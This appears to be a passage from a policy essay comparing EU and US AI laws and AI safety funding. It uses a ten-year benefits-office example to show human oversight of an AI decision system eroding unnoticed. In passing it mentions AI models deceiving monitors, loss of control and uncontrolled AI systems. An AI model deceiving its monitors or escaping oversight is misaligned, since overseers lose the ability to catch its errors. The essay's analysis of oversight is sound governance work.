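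Since 2018, European data protection law has given people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score calculated by a German company could itself be such a decision if a lender relied heavily on it. An organization therefore can't always avoid the rule by having a person approve the computer's output.

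Even a law that recognizes a slow risk does little about it if people can't carry out these duties. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that evidence mostly contradicts their central assumption, since people often fail to correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green argues that the policies can also do harm by giving governments an excuse to adopt flawed systems, and that agencies should have to show that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

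The timing is also uncertain. The Act's incident rule for high-risk systems was originally due to start on August 2, 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still lists that date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems. Under the proposal, the requirements would apply to systems that decide on benefits by December 2027 at the latest.

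### Ten years in a benefits office

A benefits office that gradually stops checking an AI system's decisions makes the differences between these laws easier to see. Suppose it handles 50,000 claims a year and uses a system built on a frontier model. Officials lose their ability to check it over ten years:

| Year | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Officials read every decision |
| 3 | They read a random one in fifty |
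| 6 | They read only the decisions that a second AI system flags |
| 8 | The last official who can explain a refusal without using AI retires |
| 10 | The system misapplies a new housing rule and wrongly refuses 3,000 claims |

If all the laws and bills were in force wherever the office was, they would first require someone to act at very different times:

| Rule | When someone must act because of the decline |
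|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Never |
| FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill | Never |
| EU serious-incident rule | Year 10, once the provider connects the refusals to the system |
| EU data protection law | Year 3, unless another law permits automated decisions with safeguards |
| EU human-oversight duties | From year 1, with a clear breach by year 8 |

The answers under the American laws would be the same if the benefits office wrongly refused 300,000 claims instead of 3,000. The model does what the office asked, so nobody has lost control of it in the sense these laws use, and it commits no crime and helps nobody make a weapon. Its developer would still have to publish a safety plan and review it every year, but the plan would not have to mention benefits offices.

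Under the EU's incident rule, the provider might have to report earlier if the system's accuracy fell. The Commission's draft guidance lists a significant drop in accuracy as a possible incident or malfunction, according to the law firm Hunton. But a slow drop may never look significant. If accuracy fell steadily from 96% in year 1 to 90% in year 11, the error rate would rise from 4% to 10%, but accuracy would fall by only 0.6 percentage points a year. An official who compared each year with the one before would see little change. Moore and colleagues found that people judge the weather in a similar way, by comparing it with recent years.

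The office could detect this decline with fairly little work by reading a random one in fifty of its decisions, or 1,000 a year. The difference between two neighboring years would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, too large to reliably detect a real change of 0.6 points. Between years 1 and 11, the real change would be 6 points and the standard error about 1.1 points, so the decline would be unmistakable. The office would need to keep its first-year figures, continue the random sample and retain people who could recognize a mistake.

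In the example, the office stops doing two of these things. From year 6, officials read only what another AI system flags, so their sample no longer represents all decisions. From year 8, nobody can judge a refusal independently. By the time an accuracy problem is large enough to report, the office can no longer discover it. An incident rule relies on somebody noticing the incident, which becomes less likely as oversight erodes.

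The human-oversight duties start much earlier, but Articles 14 and 26 don't specify how many decisions an official must read or how often the office must test whether its staff can still find errors. The office could therefore claim in year 3, and perhaps in year 6, that its oversight was adequate. A regulator might disagree after an inspection, or a claimant could ask for an explanation that the office struggled to give. If neither happened, the breach could continue until the refusals in year 10.

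A legislature could close much of this gap by requiring a yearly test on a random sample and publication of the result. New York City has enforced a similar rule for hiring software since July 2023. Employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The rule applies even if no one has suffered discrimination.

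### Why many laws are built around events

The timing makes it less likely that lawmakers wrote event-based definitions because journalists report events. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in response to the *Exxon Valdez* spill, but nobody has died in a catastrophe of the kind SB 53 describes. A legislator proposed SB 53 in January 2025, 20 months before Jacob Coxon's resignation set off the surge of extinction stories. The FRONTIER Act also came before the surge. SB 53's opening findings refer to the work of an expert group that the governor had convened and to testimony at legislative hearings.

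Event-based definitions are also easier to comply with and enforce. A company can tell whether it must report a stolen model, and a court can decide whether it reported the theft. It would be much harder to prosecute one company for contributing 2% of a general loss of human influence. Many slow harms also depend more on the organizations that use AI than on those that build it, so a law about developers will tend to miss these harms even if legislators care about them.

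Companies have their own reason to prefer high thresholds, because a law with a high threshold rarely applies to them. Culpepper's work on takeover rules suggests that companies can get such thresholds more easily when voters aren't watching. If that happened here, low coverage might still be part of the explanation, but by reducing the opposition companies faced rather than by making legislators think slow risks were unimportant.

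Much of the similarity between the American laws comes from copying. New York amended its law to use California's definition, Anthropic took its draft threshold from the same source, and the FRONTIER Act has the same thresholds. The two state laws and two federal proposals could therefore all reflect one decision in California, which would make them weaker evidence of a preference for sudden harms. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that measures in five states, including California and New York, also share core priorities with international approaches, especially the publication of safety plans.

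No published count appears to separate AI laws about slow harms from those about sudden ones. Such a count would need to group laws that share a text and record what each law requires as well as what it mentions. The EU Act mentions both fundamental rights and critical infrastructure, while SB 53 mentions oversight but has no rule for the benefits office. A count based only on topics could put both laws in the same category.

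News coverage may affect how strict a law is more than which risks it covers. Hashim argues that a summer of incidents with uncontrolled AI systems, along with employees' warnings, had made Congress more open to strong rules by October 2026. If that is right, bills written after September should have tougher penalties or lower thresholds than earlier ones. If coverage also affects which harms laws address, new bills should add the kinds of harm that were in the news, and heavy reporting on erosion of oversight should be followed by bills that mention it.

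### Where the research money goes

No public breakdown of AI safety funding seems to separate slow risks from sudden ones. Existing figures usually group spending by funder, as Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023) mainly does. Grant databases tend to list the recipient, date, amount and broad program area, so separating slow from sudden risks would require reading the grants and classifying each one.

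Many grants are difficult to classify as funding for either discrete incidents or slow risks. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, could help a company catch a model preparing to deceive it, and could also help officials understand an AI system's decisions for decades to come. Suppose a funder spends $20 million on biological weapons and cyberattacks, $5 million on gradual disempowerment, and $75 million on research that could serve either purpose. Slow risks then get anywhere from 5% to 80% of the money, depending on how one counts the shared research.

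Calls for proposals give a rougher picture, but they show what funders asked for. In February 2025, Coefficient Giving, a large American funder then called Open Philanthropy, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research. The call listed 21 research areas, many of them about detecting or preventing bad behavior by models. Such behavior could end in a sudden takeover, but better tools for detecting it would also slow the erosion of oversight.

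In 2024, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, issued a call for proposals on a slow risk. It offered up to $4 million for projects to counter the concentration of power through AI and preserve meaningful human agency. This is probably the closest of these calls to gradual disempowerment, though concentrated power is a different risk.

Britain's AISI announced £8.5 million in May 2024 for research on systemic AI safety. The program aimed to make society more resilient to AI and was not specifically about slow risks. Its examples included deepfakes, cyberattacks, and failures in sectors such as finance and healthcare. AISI's Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with more than £15 million from several funders to support research on keeping AI systems under human control.

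These calls suggest that more money was available for controlling models than for protecting people's place in institutions. They aren't enough to establish the ratio, because the amounts cover different periods, some are upper limits rather than actual spending, and other funders may have supported work on slow risks without a public call. The calls also predate the surge of September 2026, so they don't show how funders reacted to it.

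### What funders respond to

Funders may follow the news, as governments sometimes seem to. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became AISI. AI was in the papers every day, and ministers wanted Britain to lead on it. But ministers and reporters could both have been responding to a sudden advance in what AI could do.

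AISI's later history fits a political explanation better. When the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, it stressed weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. News coverage alone doesn't explain that choice, because bias and the loss of privacy were among the most common AI harms in the newspapers that Allaham and colleagues had sampled. AISI still worked on slow risks under its new name, tracking the weakening of people's ability to monitor AI systems.

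Funders may also prefer problems they can measure. A researcher can propose to reduce how often a model deceives a monitor from 10% to 5%, and the funder can check in a year whether it worked. A project to preserve citizens' influence over the state has no such test. Duvenaud has similarly called the central claims about disempowerment hard to measure. If this is the main obstacle, funding for slow risks should start to grow once someone builds a credible index of them, even if newspapers ignore those risks.

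The third possibility is that funders look for neglected problems, which would counteract the influence of news coverage. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major focus in 2016, long before most newspapers took much interest. It chose causes by their importance, their neglectedness and how much progress funding could make possible. The Future of Life Institute's call on power also came out before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper on gradual disempowerment in January 2025. In both cases, something other than heavy coverage must have given the funders the idea.

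But neglect doesn't automatically make a problem attractive. If each doubling of spending on a problem buys the same amount of progress, the value of an extra dollar is roughly:

importance × progress per doubling ÷ money already spent

Suppose a slow risk and a sudden one are equally important, and the slow one gets $20 million a year while the sudden one gets $200 million. If doubling the money buys one fifth as much progress on the slow risk as on the sudden one, an extra dollar still does twice as much good on the slow risk, because it has a tenth of the funding. If doubling buys only a twentieth as much, the extra dollar does half as much good there. A funder who looks for neglected problems could therefore reasonably leave gradual disempowerment short of money. Duvenaud thinks gradual disempowerment is both more neglected and harder to make progress on, so whether it should get the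 extra dollar depends on which difference is larger.

The September surge could help distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could take every AI safety grant from the two years on either side of it and have people who don't know the dates classify each as mainly about slow risks, mainly about sudden ones, or useful for both. Funders who follow the news should have moved toward extinction and loss of control within a few months, allowing for the time needed to approve grants. Funders who look for neglected problems should have moved away from those risks as other money arrived. Funders who want measurable problems should have changed little in September and more after a new benchmark or index came out.
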